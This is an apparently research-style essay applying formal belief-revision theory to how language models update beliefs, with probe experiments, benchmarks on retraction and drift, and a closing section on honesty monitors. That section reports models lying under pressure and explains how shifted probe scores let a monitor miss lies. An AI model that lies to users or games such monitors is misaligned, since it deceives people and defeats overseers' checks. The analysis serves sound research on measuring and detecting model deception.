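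Requiring the fewest possible changes does not exclude these agents either. Suppose one candidate for K∗p counts as closer to K than another if the beliefs on which it differs from K are a proper subset of those on which the other differs. Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, proves that no candidate is then closer than any other. Let K′ and K″ both be closed, consistent and contain p, and let X be in K′ but not in K″. K″ loses the old belief ¬p ∨ X, because together with p it would imply X, while K′ keeps it. But K′ gains p ∧ X, which K″ does not. For example, the agent who remembers that copper conducts electricity acquires the belief "The bridge is closed and copper conducts electricity", a change the forgetful agent avoids.

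The number of statements that change depends on which statements the tester lists. If the list includes many conjunctions of the premise with old beliefs, a model that keeps all its old beliefs will seem to have changed more than one that lost them. The list of unrelated statements should contain plain facts that do not mention the premise.

### Parikh's relevance axiom

*Belief revision and relevance* states the missing demand in words: an agent should keep every belief that is irrelevant to the premise. The hard part is defining relevance. Parikh's definition uses vocabulary. A belief set splits into two parts if two sentences with no basic sentences in common, x and y, together generate all of it, so that K = Cn({x, y}). The relevance axiom, which Parikh calls P, then requires that if a premise p uses only the vocabulary of x,

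K∗p = (Cn({x}) ∘ p) + y,

where ∘ is revision within x's part of the language. The agent revises the part that p is about and puts y back untouched.

In Parikh's example, someone believes that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, and nothing else. He then meets Susan and finds that she is not beautiful. The axiom requires him to keep believing that Barbara is rich. Full meet revision violates the axiom because it would leave him believing only that Susan is not beautiful. If he had originally believed that Barbara made her money as the agent of Susan, a beautiful model, the two beliefs would be connected and the axiom would allow him to reconsider both.

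Parikh proved that every belief set has a unique finest division into separate subjects, and that some revision operation satisfies the axiom together with all six postulates. Later work distinguished two readings of the axiom. Both require y to survive when the agent revises x, but only the strong reading also forbids y from influencing how the agent revises x. A tester can check the strong reading by placing "The bridge is closed" after a few facts about metals in one context and after a few facts about poetry in another. The score for the claim that the ferry is full should rise by the same amount in both.

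Whether two subjects are separate depends on the agent's beliefs. In the harbour example, the rule "Either the bridge is open or the ferry is full" puts the bridge and the ferry in the same part and leaves copper in another. But if the model also believes that the bridge has an electric motor with copper wiring, and that the motor would fail if copper did not conduct, then copper is linked to the bridge and the axiom no longer requires the belief about copper to stay the same. Real knowledge contains many weak links like this. Probabilities handle them better because a weak link can justify just a small change.

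The probabilistic counterpart of irrelevance is independence, P(E ∧ X) = P(E) · P(X), which a tester can check before adding the premise. If "The bridge is closed" scores 0.30 and an unrelated statement scores 0.50, their conjunction should score 0.15. Coherence alone allows anything from 0 to 0.30, so the check can detect a failure of independence. The check is almost useless for the copper statement, which scores 0.97, because coherence already limits the conjunction to between 0.27 and 0.30. The list of unrelated statements should therefore include some that the model is unsure about.

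### Random characters and unrelated premises

Schouten and colleagues measured how far probe scores move after text that should not move them. Their score E1 replaces the letters of the premise with random ones, and E2 replaces the premise with an unrelated one. Both divide the resulting movement by the effect of the real premise, PE:

E1 = |p(h; random) − p(h)| / |PE|

E2 = |p(h; unrelated) − p(h)| / |PE|

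A value of 1 means the irrelevant text moved the hypothesis as far as the relevant premise did. The results are for Llama 2 7B, with each probe at its most accurate layer.

| Source of the score | Science questions, E1 | Science questions, E2 | Picture descriptions, E1 | Picture descriptions, E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, fitted without premises | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Mass-mean, fitted without premises | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
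| Logistic regression, fitted with premises | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Mass-mean, fitted with premises | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| The model's own output probabilities | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 1.41 |

Most of the probes fitted without premises reacted to nonsense about as strongly as to the relevant premise. Probes fitted with premises did better, but irrelevant text still had more than half the effect of the real premise. The 13-billion-parameter model was not consistently better than the smaller one. The model's own choice between "correct" and "incorrect" (bottom row) was just as easily disturbed, which suggests that the probes are not the only problem. In *AGM-Bench*, too, newer models often failed to keep unrelated beliefs stable in their answers.

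The ratios are hard to interpret because they divide by how much the premise moves the score. In the harbour example, random characters moved the ferry's score by 0.04 and the premise moved it by 0.38, which gives an E1 of about 0.11. If the premise had moved it by only 0.02, the same 0.04 would have given an E1 of 2. Schouten and colleagues report trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme values, but a probe that barely reacts to anything can still get the same ratio as one that reacts strongly to everything.

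A small premise effect can also be the right response. If a model already assigns probability 1 to a premise q, then P(h | q) = P(h) and the ideal effect is zero. Many of the science premises are elementary, such as the fact that the Milky Way is made of stars. On those items, E1 may look worse for models with better scientific knowledge.

The choice of denominator may explain much of the improvement from fitting probes with premises. For logistic regression on the science questions, relevant premises moved the average score by about 0.27 when the probe was fitted without premises and 0.41 when it was fitted with them. If random characters had moved both probes' scores equally far, this larger premise effect alone would have lowered E1 from 1.04 to about 0.68, compared with the actual 0.52. The calculation is rough because E1 averages ratios rather than dividing one average by another, but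 it suggests that the improvement came mostly from a greater response to relevant premises and less from greater stability under random characters. Testers should report both movements alongside the ratio.

Some of the "unrelated" premises are related. For example, those for a science question about why fog reduces visibility include the claim that clouds and dust block visible light. For the picture descriptions, the replacement comes from a different picture, but the prompt presents it as a description of the original one. A reader who learns that the picture shows a man playing guitar has good reason to doubt that it shows men eating in a restaurant. Some of the movement in E2 is therefore reasonable, and E1 is the cleaner measure of instability.

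Even E1 leaves out the direction of the movement because it uses absolute values, so random errors that cancel out on average still produce a high E1. Signed averages would distinguish such noise from a systematic effect, such as one that lowers the scores of true statements.

A score can change without the model losing the fact behind it. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) traces what happens inside a model when irrelevant text comes before a factual question. The signal for the right attribute stays effectively unchanged at the subject's position (the word "France" in a question about France, for example). But the irrelevant words add their own associations, which can be present alongside the correct information at the position where the model predicts its answer. If truth probes face the same interference, copper's score could fall after a premise about a bridge because the premise added associations,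 while the belief about copper stayed intact. A probe refitted in the new context could then still recover the belief.

### Relabelling a probe and filling a prompt

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested stability on a larger scale, with sixteen open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Their framework, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), uses statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some are true, some are false, and others are neither because they refer to familiar fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") or use invented names ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). A retraction is a true statement that counts as believed at first but not after a change in conditions.

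The framework has two arms, one that changes the probe and one that changes the prompt. In the probe arm, Dies and colleagues trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, retrained it with the invented statements relabelled as true, and counted the true statements it no longer classified as true. In the prompting arm, they put 100 invented statements before a question about a true statement and recorded whether the model called it true, false or neither. They repeated both arms with fiction in place of the invented statements.

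| Subject | Probe arm, invented names | Probe arm, fiction | Prompting arm, invented names | Prompting arm, fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Words | 32.7% | 4.1% | 21.4% | 18.4% |

The 32.7% measures how hard it is to draw a line with true and invented statements on one side and everything else on the other. It is not evidence about belief revision, because the probe arm places no premise in the context. The model receives no new information, and its activations for each true statement are identical before and after. Only the labels and the probe change. Drawing the line is evidently hard in the word data, perhaps partly because invented statements outnumber true ones there (3,500 to 2,469), unlike in the city and medicine data. As a control, Dies and colleagues labelled random vectors as true instead of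 the invented statements. For cities, this caused 1.8% retractions, almost as many as the invented statements did.

The prompting arm does test the model, and its results are worse than they first appear because the percentages are shares of all the true statements, including those the models rejected from the start. After reading about invented cities, models abandoned 59% of the true statements about cities that they had initially accepted. The corresponding figures are 66% for medicines and 53% for words. Statements about Norminsk have no bearing on where Surat is, so these look like clear failures to keep unrelated beliefs stable.

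However, the models' answers were unreliable even without any context. They called only 61% of the true city statements true, and about 40% of the statements about medicines and words, whereas the probe accepted 94% of the city statements. One of the answer options was "neither true nor false", and a prompt with a hundred such statements may have made models more likely to choose it. The prompting arm also has no control with 100 ordinary truths or 100 lines of random characters, so the effect of a prompt's length can't be separated from the effect of its content. But length alone would not explain why invented names caused more retractions than fiction in every subject.

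### Why true statements keep company with true ones

A reader who has read a hundred statements about places that don't exist might reasonably doubt the next one. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that language models would learn to do the same because statements that appear together in ordinary text, as in their toy model's training data, may tend to be all true or all false. They checked this truth co-occurrence hypothesis on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each mentioned event happened. About 2.1% of the events the annotators were certain about had not happened. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but the actual rate was about twice as high, at 0.09%.

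In their toy model, each training example has the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores whether y was correct can do no better than predict the correct y′ with a probability of about ρ. A model that notices a false y knows that y′ is random too. With many possible attributes, noticing saves

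H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits per example, which is 0.72 bits when ρ = 0.8 and 0.08 bits when ρ = 0.99. Even the smaller saving was enough for a one-layer model to develop a truth direction, though only after about 7,500 training batches.

The attention layer adds contributions from x and y, which partly cancel when y is the correct attribute of x. A true pair therefore leaves a shorter vector than a false one. The next step rescales every vector to the same length, which magnifies the signal for y′ more after a true pair and so makes the model more confident than it is after a false one.

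Llama 3 8B behaves similarly. Ravfogel and colleagues asked it to complete sentences about which language a person speaks, after two true or two false sentences. The correct language was about 4.55 times less probable after the false sentences. Adding the model's truth direction to its activations at layer 11 tended to raise this probability again, even with the false sentences still in the context. The experiment did not test random text, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from distrust after false sentences and how much from added confidence after true ones.

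### Learning that someone said it

These results suggest the best defence of a model that seems to violate minimal change. The postulates treat the premise p as all the new information, but a model that reads p also learns that this speaker says p. If p is false, the statement is evidence about the speaker and can rationally lower the model's trust in what follows.

Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a speaker is careful and right 99% of the time, and otherwise thinks the speaker is guessing and right half the time. The speaker then says that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which the reader knows to be false. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the speaker is careful becomes

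0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.15,

and the speaker's expected reliability falls from 0.94 to 0.57. If the speaker next says that the bridge is closed, which the reader had given a probability of 0.30, the reader should raise it only to 0.37. Without the remark about gravity, she should have raised it to 0.87. Gravity has nothing to do with the bridge, yet the false claim rightly changes what she believes about it.

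This defence does not apply to every loss. If a reader thinks a speaker is guessing, the speaker's claim gives her no evidence either way, so she should return to the probability she would have given it on her own. She should go lower only if she thinks the speaker is usually wrong. Distrust can also be limited to one topic. After defending false claims about chakras, Gemma still answered general questions well.

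Distrust can lower a model's scores only if those scores reflected trust in the speaker to begin with. Scoring a statement and its negation separately, with nothing else in the context, tests for this. On an open question, a model that gave every speaker as much credit as this reader does at the start would score each at about 0.94. If the two scores instead add up to roughly 1, the model is giving bare statements little credit, and distrust can't explain much of a later fall. The premise in the harbour example was also plausible and gave no reason to distrust the speaker, so the fall in copper's score from 0.97 to 0.84 needs another explanation.

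The probe may partly measure whether the model judges the earlier text to be true. In the toy model, the truth signal is present at the second subject, x′, before the second sentence can be true or false, so it can only be about the first sentence. If large models carry such a signal forward along the same direction, a false premise could lower the probe score of the statement that follows, even though the model still believes that statement.

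### Separating distrust from noise

The most useful control varies the speaker. The tester writes a dialogue in which speaker A makes an unrelated true or false claim that the model classifies correctly. Then either A or a second speaker, B, states the target. The target should be a statement the model has no firm belief about, so that trust in the speaker can affect the result. One further version replaces A's claim with random characters of the same length. Another replaces the target with a question such as "When does the ferry leave?", which can't be true or false.

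| Explanation | A's claim is false instead of true | B states the target instead of A | A question replaces the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | No consistent difference | No consistent difference | Moves as erratically as the target |
| Distrust of the speaker | Target's score falls | Fall mostly disappears | No fall |
| Verdict carried over from earlier text | Target's score falls | Fall remains | Score falls too |

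The tester should average signed changes over many targets so that noise cancels out. The true and false claims should be about the same subject and equally surprising as text. Otherwise, the model may be reacting to an odd sentence rather than a false one. If the score falls about as far when B speaks as when A does, the model may be treating the whole conversation as fiction. Making B an encyclopedia would help rule that out.

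Schouten and colleagues' existing data allow part of the comparison, because they include both prompts that deny an unrelated truth and random strings labelled "correct" and "incorrect". Calling a random string incorrect is hardly a mistake. If the label "incorrect" lowered the scores of later truths only when attached to a real premise, that would be evidence of distrust. If it lowered them equally when attached to random strings, the probe would probably be reacting to the word itself.

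## Repeated revision: retractions, order and changing facts

In ordinary conversations, people state many premises and later retract some of them. A user might say that the bridge is closed, then that the ferry is full, and ten messages later that the bridge was open all along. The six basic postulates apply to each step separately but place few limits on how one step should affect the next.

### Why a belief set does not determine the next revision

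Suppose two residents of the harbour town believe that the bridge is open and the ferry is running. They then learn that at least one is out of service. One resident was surer about the bridge, so she gives up her belief about the ferry, while the other was surer about the ferry and gives up her belief about the bridge. Neither is unreasonable, although they started with the same beliefs and learned the same thing. Friedman and Halpern (1996), in *Belief Revision: A Critique*, use a case of this form to argue that revision cannot depend on the belief set alone.

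The residents differ in how they rank the possibilities. In the standard picture, an agent ranks possible worlds by plausibility and believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked ones. When she learns p, the most plausible worlds in which p is true move to the top. Booth and Meyer (2011) point out in *Admissible and Restrained Revision* that the AGM postulates fix which worlds end up at the top but leave the rest of the new ranking open. If her next premise contradicts her beliefs, it rules out every world at the top, and her new beliefs depend on how she ranked the others.

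In the AGM model, if q is compatible with what the agent believes after learning p, the supplementary postulates make learning p and then q equivalent to learning "p and q" at once. Language models' answers, however, often depend on whether they receive information in steps or all at once. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn tasks, reports that models failed many tasks that they could solve when given the same information upfront. Users' demands escalate in some of these tasks, so the premises were not always compatible, but the same comparison would work with compatible premises.

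A language model does not need to store a ranking of possibilities. Friedman and Halpern describe a theory by Lehmann that effectively treats an agent's state as the sequence of its observations. This suits language models, whose activations depend only on their fixed weights and the text so far. So every statement on a tester's list can have the same score in two contexts but different scores once the same premise is added to both. This difference does not violate the postulates, because the model may have ranked the less plausible possibilities differently in the two contexts.

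### The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, Darwiche and Pearl (1997) argued that the AGM postulates permit improper responses to sequences of observations, and proposed four additional postulates. In the table, the agent learns p first and q second.

| Postulate | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If q implies p, she ends up with the same beliefs as if she had learned only q. | She hears that a ferry is late, then that two ferries are late. The first report makes no difference. |
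| C2 | If q contradicts p, she ends up with the same beliefs as if she had learned only q. | She hears that the bridge is closed, then that it is open. |
| C3 | If q alone would lead her to believe p, she still believes p after learning both. | A long queue for the ferry would convince her that the bridge is closed. If she has already heard that it is closed, the queue does not make her doubt it. |
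| C4 | If q alone would not lead her to reject p, she does not reject p after learning both. | News of a holiday would not convince her that the bridge is open, so it does not do so after she hears that it is closed. |

C2 is the hardest to accept in full. Freund and Lehmann showed that it contradicts the AGM postulates if revision depends only on the belief set, so Darwiche and Pearl had to apply it to richer states that include a ranking. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* endorses C3 and C4 but not the full set. C2 also gives an odd result for compound premises. Suppose someone hears "The bridge and the tunnel are closed" and then "The bridge is open". The second sentence contradicts the first as a whole, so C2 requires her to treat the tunnel as if nobody had mentioned it. Most people would still believe the tunnel is closed, and a model that does the same should not count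 as failing. A test of C2 should therefore put each claim in its own sentence.

Even with separate sentences, the four postulates allow an agent to give up beliefs she should keep. In an example from Darwiche and Pearl, you see a strange animal that appears to be a bird, and then notice that it is red. An expert then tells you that it is a mammal. You should still believe that it is red. But natural revision, a well-known method that satisfies all four postulates, makes you give up that belief. It changes the ranking as little as possible, so learning "red" raises only the red birds and leaves the ranking of the non-birds unchanged. *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (Jin and Thielscher, 2006) adds an independence postulate to prevent this. If learning q alone would not lead the agent to reject p, she must still believe p after learning p and then q.

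A tester cannot require all of these conditions together with Parikh's relevance axiom, because *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* shows that the four postulates conflict with it. Booth and Chandler, in *The Irreducibility of Iterated to Single Revision*, argue that even a complete ranking of worlds may not determine the outcome of repeated revision. Suppose you think a party is too far out of town for either Pam or Sam to attend. You then learn that Pam is going, and later that Sam is going. You will still expect Pam if you think they have never met, but you may conclude that she has changed her plans if you think they dislike each other. Yet in both cases you could have reacted the same way to any single piece of news about the two. A model's reactions to two premises tested separately therefore may not predict its reaction to one followed by the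 other.

### Corrections, withdrawals and changes in the world

Friedman and Halpern's main criticism is that theorists defend such postulates by intuition without describing the scenario they have in mind. If an agent's observations are always true, she can never observe p and then its negation, so C2 never applies. If she weighs observations against her earlier beliefs, even the success postulate can fail, as it does for Delgrande's agent.

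They suggest that the agent treat an unreliable sensor's reading as known and infer the state of the world from it. The same approach works for conversations. A model can be certain that the user first wrote "closed" and later wrote "open". Both facts stay true, and only the conclusion drawn about the bridge changes.

Those implications depend on the type of message. The numbers below use Delgrande's formula for reports from a source that is right 80% of the time. "The bridge is closed" starts with a probability of 0.30, and in every row except the last, the bridge either stays open or stays closed all day.

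| What follows "The bridge is closed" | "The bridge is closed now" | "The bridge was closed this morning" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| A withdrawal: "Ignore that, I was guessing." | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A second, equally reliable source reports that it is open | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A correction: "I misread the notice. It has been open all day." | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A change: "It has just reopened." | Low | About 0.63 |

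The correction cancels the first report, so only the correction counts, as C2 requires. If the reports came from two independent sources, C2 would still give 0.10, but the reports would have equal weight and should cancel out. A model would then be right to return to 0.30, even though this violates C2.

The last two rows show the difference between revision and Katsuno and Mendelzon's update. Both messages imply that the bridge is open now, so a tester needs to score the statement about the morning to tell them apart. If that score stays high after a correction, the model may have treated the correction as a report that the world had changed.

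### Three tests on activations

In the simplest test, the tester asserts a premise, such as "The bridge is closed", retracts it and calculates the residue, as for a supposition that has ended. After the retraction, the premise and its consequences should return to their starting scores, while the score for "The user first said that the bridge was closed" should stay near 1. The tester has to score a new copy of the premise placed after the retraction. The model's activations at each point depend only on the text so far, so a probe applied at the original sentence would never detect the retraction. As a control, the tester can replace the assertion with a question about the bridge, as in the supposition test. A second control replaces the retraction with a neutral message.

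The second test swaps the order of two compatible premises E and F that describe the same moment:

order gap(X) = |s(X | E, F) − s(X | F, E)|.

A Bayesian who becomes certain of both premises ends up with P(X | E ∧ F) whichever comes first, so the gap between the two orders should be zero whatever the threshold. Position alone may affect a probe, so the tester should also swap two irrelevant sentences and check whether swapping the real premises produces a larger gap. If one speaker gives contradictory premises, there should be a gap, because the later premise should prevail.

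The third test replaces a value several times. The context gives the ferry's departure time as three o'clock, then four, then five, and the tester scores a separate statement for each time. Only the statement with the most recent value, five o'clock, should reach the threshold. At most one of the times can be correct, so coherent scores add up to at most 1. Scores of 0.7 for five o'clock and 0.6 for three add up to 1.3, which would mean that the new value had not fully replaced the old one.

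### Old values in the answer, current values in the activations

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the third test, though with a different kind of probe. In their simplest task, a prompt gives a variable a value and then reassigns it k times, and the model has to give the current value. They control the prompt's length with unrelated lines. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect without reassignments.

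| Prompt length | Accuracy with 2 old values | Accuracy with 8 old values |
|---|---|---|
| 20 lines | 91% | 51% |
| 40 lines | 85% | 45% |
| 80 lines | 70% | 38% |

Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the same variable. Larger models tolerated more updates. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts even after brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Newer models still failed when the updates depended on one another. In warehouse and software-build logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. In nine of Opus's failures, the response ran out of space. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final state.

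Guo and colleagues examined the smaller models' internal states using 1,200 dialogues in which users revise their preferences about meals, music or learning. They trained a linear probe on the final layer, at the position where the answer begins, to identify the current value from 21 candidates, and tested it only on unseen dialogues. When Qwen answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 82.2%. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave 3.2% to 6.4%. After adjusting for prompt length, the real probes' scores were only about seven percentage points lower when the models gave old values than when they answered correctly.

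Guo and colleagues write that their probe measures "recoverable task information, not a belief state", so the result does not show that the model believed the current value and failed to report it. They trained the probe to find the most recent update, and the model may never use that information. The probe also divides a total probability of 1 among the candidate values, so it cannot show whether the model represents both the old and the new value as true. A frozen truth probe that scored each value separately could show this.

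The preference dialogues describe changes in what the user prefers. A user who switches from a gluten-free diet to a Mediterranean one was not wrong before, so an agent that handles the change correctly is updating in Katsuno and Mendelzon's sense. Errors on these dialogues are therefore failures to keep track of time more than violations of C2.

### Why retraction is hard when the old text stays in view

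A person who accepts a correction can stop thinking about the old claim, but a language model still has the activations at the old sentence. Whenever a later token draws on the earlier text, the model has to favour the new sentence over the old one again.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-layer model that copies a value with a probability equal to the attention on it. If the current value has attention score s and the old values have scores s₁ to s_k, the odds of copying the current value rather than any old one are

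e^(s/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + … + e^(s_k/T)),

where T is a constant that controls how sharply attention favours high scores. Every additional old value lowers the odds, even though the current value's score stays the same. With equal scores and eight old values, the model would be right one time in nine. Qwen's 38% to 51% shows that it does favour the latest value, but not strongly enough.

Redirecting attention inside the models provides causal evidence. Guo and colleagues used a parser to locate the current and old values, then raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 42% to 89%, and every answer that had been correct stayed correct. A written reminder of the current value raised accuracy only to 65%. The mechanism may vary between models. Qwen's share of attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when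 it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly, but for Llama the difference was only 1.2 points, which could be chance.

Another disadvantage of retractions is that they usually repeat the claim they withdraw. In one comparison, a user mentions an old preference and makes clear that it is no longer current. Moving this message closer to the question raised the rate at which Qwen answered with the old preference from 14.8% to 36.7%, although the wording and the number of mentions stayed the same. GPT-4o never answered with the old preference in either position. An assert-then-retract test should therefore compare "Ignore my first message" with "It is not true that the bridge is closed". If only the second leaves a residue, the repeated words are probably responsible.

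### Retracting evidence

Retracting evidence is harder than replacing a value, because the agent also has to undo the conclusions it drew from that evidence. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) test this in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* with a benchmark called BeliefTrack. In one task, the model sees triples of numbers labelled YES or NO and lists every candidate rule that fits them. In the other, it lists the faults that could explain readings from an electrical circuit. A program computes the correct list after every turn, and the benchmark counts three types of failure.

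- **Failed Stay:** new evidence is redundant, but the model's list is wrong.
- **Failed Update:** a correction replaces earlier evidence, and the model does not move to the right list.
- **Failed Isolation:** the model is right without irrelevant text and wrong with it. The irrelevant text may, for example, appeal to authority.

Failed Update resembles a test of C2, but it requires more. The model may have to restore a rule that the mistaken evidence had eliminated, so it must keep track of which evidence eliminated the rule, information that a belief set does not contain.

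These are the failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching the correct list.

| Task and failure | Before training | Trained on this task | Trained on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, Failed Stay | 47.0% | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Rules, Failed Update | 60.0% | 8.0% | 34.0% |
| Rules, Failed Isolation | 83.7% | 18.6% | 41.9% |
| Circuits, Failed Stay | 43.2% | 12.1% | 20.0% |
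| Circuits, Failed Update | 62.7% | 15.9% | 21.4% |
| Circuits, Failed Isolation | 95.4% | 16.3% | 34.9% |

The scoring is strict because an item counts as failed if any of three runs fails. If runs failed independently, an item failure rate of 47% would mean that a single run failed about 19% of the time. Across both models and tasks, training reduced failures by an average of 70.9%. Failures also fell on the untrained task, which suggests that the model learned something general about handling evidence. Instructions to track the evidence carefully helped much less than training and sometimes made the results worse.

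Xu and colleagues stopped the conversation at each turn and asked the model to rank the candidates. They call this probing, though it does not involve activations. After a correction, candidates that should have returned often stayed low in the ranking. Sometimes the model ranked a correct candidate first but still left it off its list, so part of the failure was in producing the answer.

Their steering experiment does use activations. They collected prompts that the trained model got right and the original got wrong, averaged the difference between the two models' activations, and added that vector to the original model on new prompts. This reduced failures by 46.1% on average. For corrections, it reduced them by 92.3% on rules but only 23.5% on circuits. The vector captures whatever training changed on those prompts, which could include a tendency to recheck each candidate as well as a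 better record of the evidence. It is not a truth direction, and nobody has tested whether it changes truth scores.

### Drift over long contexts

Beliefs can also change over a conversation without any explicit correction. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas, safety requests and political issues before and after a long task. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral and safety questions after debating them with another model. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political positions after reading long texts, but only 10.8% after doing its own web research. When one model tried to persuade another, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while the choice of actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

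These changes may be rational, because the models had read arguments, and a good argument is a reason to reconsider. Geng and colleagues measured only answers and actions, and their topics offer few agreed labels for training a truth probe. The order test could help here, because if a model reads the same two essays in both orders and ends up agreeing with whichever came last, recency is influencing it as well as content.

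A model may also contradict its earlier view simply because it has since worked out the answer. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct and testing whether the model's choice stays the same as the context grows. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also increased logical failures.

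*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow et al., 2025) gives a Bayesian account of how context accumulates, in which each example in the prompt is evidence for a hidden concept and steering changes the concept's prior probability. The two effects add up in log odds, which explains why behaviour can change suddenly after many examples have had little visible effect. If retractions also worked by addition, one correction might not outweigh eight earlier assertions, however clearly the user withdrew them. An agent that follows C2 would give those assertions no weight. A tester can compare these possibilities by repeating a claim one, two, four or eight times before a single retraction. If the claim kept more influence after the retraction the more often it had been repeated, that would suggest that the model adds up mentions rather than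 cancelling them.

### When a lingering trace is a memory

After a retraction, the old claim should still be readable somewhere in the model's activations, because the user may ask what she said first. *AGM-Bench* found that models' answers retained retracted information, but a probe could easily find such information in activations even when the model has made no mistake. Whether the trace is an error depends on what it represents and how the model uses it.

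A trace is a memory if the score for "The user said that the bridge was closed" stays high while the scores for "The bridge is closed" and its consequences return to their earlier levels. Steering along the trace should then change the model's answers about the conversation but not its advice on how to cross the river. The trace is closer to a belief if the scores for "The bridge is closed" and "The ferry is full" stay raised and the model still recommends a detour. Scores that alternate as a model switches between two roles should be analyzed separately, because the old claim may be the other character's belief.

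Guo and colleagues compare their results to a distinction in human memory research between information that is available and information that a person can access at the right moment. When Qwen made errors, the current value was available, but the old value determined the answer. By Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, the old value therefore functioned more like a belief than the current value did. Asking the model to act on the value, for instance by choosing a restaurant, would show whether the old value also influenced the model's decisions or only the wording of one answer.

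## Which violations mislead an honesty monitor and which are benign

When Qwen answers with an out-of-date value, the answer alone doesn't show whether Qwen has made a mistake or is concealing what it believes is the right answer. An honesty monitor is meant to distinguish the two by comparing the model's answer with its belief. Violations of the postulates can make that comparison unreliable, but many of them would never change the monitor's result.

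### Lies and sincere errors

Lying here means asserting something one believes to be false. Suppose a model says that a bridge is open. If the model believes this but the bridge is closed, it has made a sincere error. If the model believes the bridge is closed, it has lied, even if the bridge has since reopened and the statement is true. To detect lies, a monitor therefore needs information about what the model believes, not about what is true.

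Many definitions also require an intention to deceive. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker wants a receiver to accept. A truth probe gives no information about intentions, so the definition here leaves them out. The word "assert" still excludes some false sentences. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a model that says Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies by language models, counts this as deceptive, but the definition here excludes it because a speaker who announces a falsehood in advance isn't really asserting it.

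Error and lying also vary separately between models. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). A test that only checked answers against the facts would have made the larger models look more honest.

### False alarms and missed lies

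Suppose the monitor raises an alarm whenever a model asserts X while the probe score for X is 0.1 or less. The monitor gives a false alarm if the model is sincere but the score is that low. It misses a lie if the model believes X is false but the score is above 0.1.

Suppose a model takes "The bridge is open" to be false, with a belief score of 0.05, and a prompt offers it a reward for reassuring travellers. If the model says that the bridge is open and the score stays at 0.05, the monitor detects the lie. But if the prompt adds 3 to the log odds, the score rises to 0.51 and the monitor misses the lie. A notice that the bridge has reopened could raise the score just as much. In that case the model may have changed its mind, and the monitor would be right not to flag the statement. For the monitor to tell these cases apart, the score must respond to evidence but not to the pressure to deceive.

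Errors that correlate with the model's statements are the most harmful. An error unrelated to what the model is about to say causes some false alarms and some missed lies. An error that raises the score of whatever the model is about to assert hides lies in particular, because a lie should get a low score. It also makes the monitor look excellent on honest statements. Probes that track the prescribed answer, like those in Jayabahu's secret-bit game, have this fault.

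### Asking for the belief in a neutral context

MASK, a benchmark of about 1,500 examples, is designed to measure what a model believes when it is not under pressure. Each example has a proposition, a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, and neutral questions about the same proposition. Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers disagree, they record no belief and do not count a lie. Otherwise, they compare the neutral answer with the answer under pressure. On 150 hand-labelled examples, the automated procedure agreed with the human labels 86.4% of the time.

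This method relies on something like the postulates because it assumes that a model's belief in the neutral context stays the same in the pressured one. That assumption is justified only if the pressure has no bearing on the proposition and the model doesn't change beliefs that new input has no bearing on. Ren and colleagues therefore avoid prompts that claim "new evidence suggests" something, because a model could reasonably change its mind in response.

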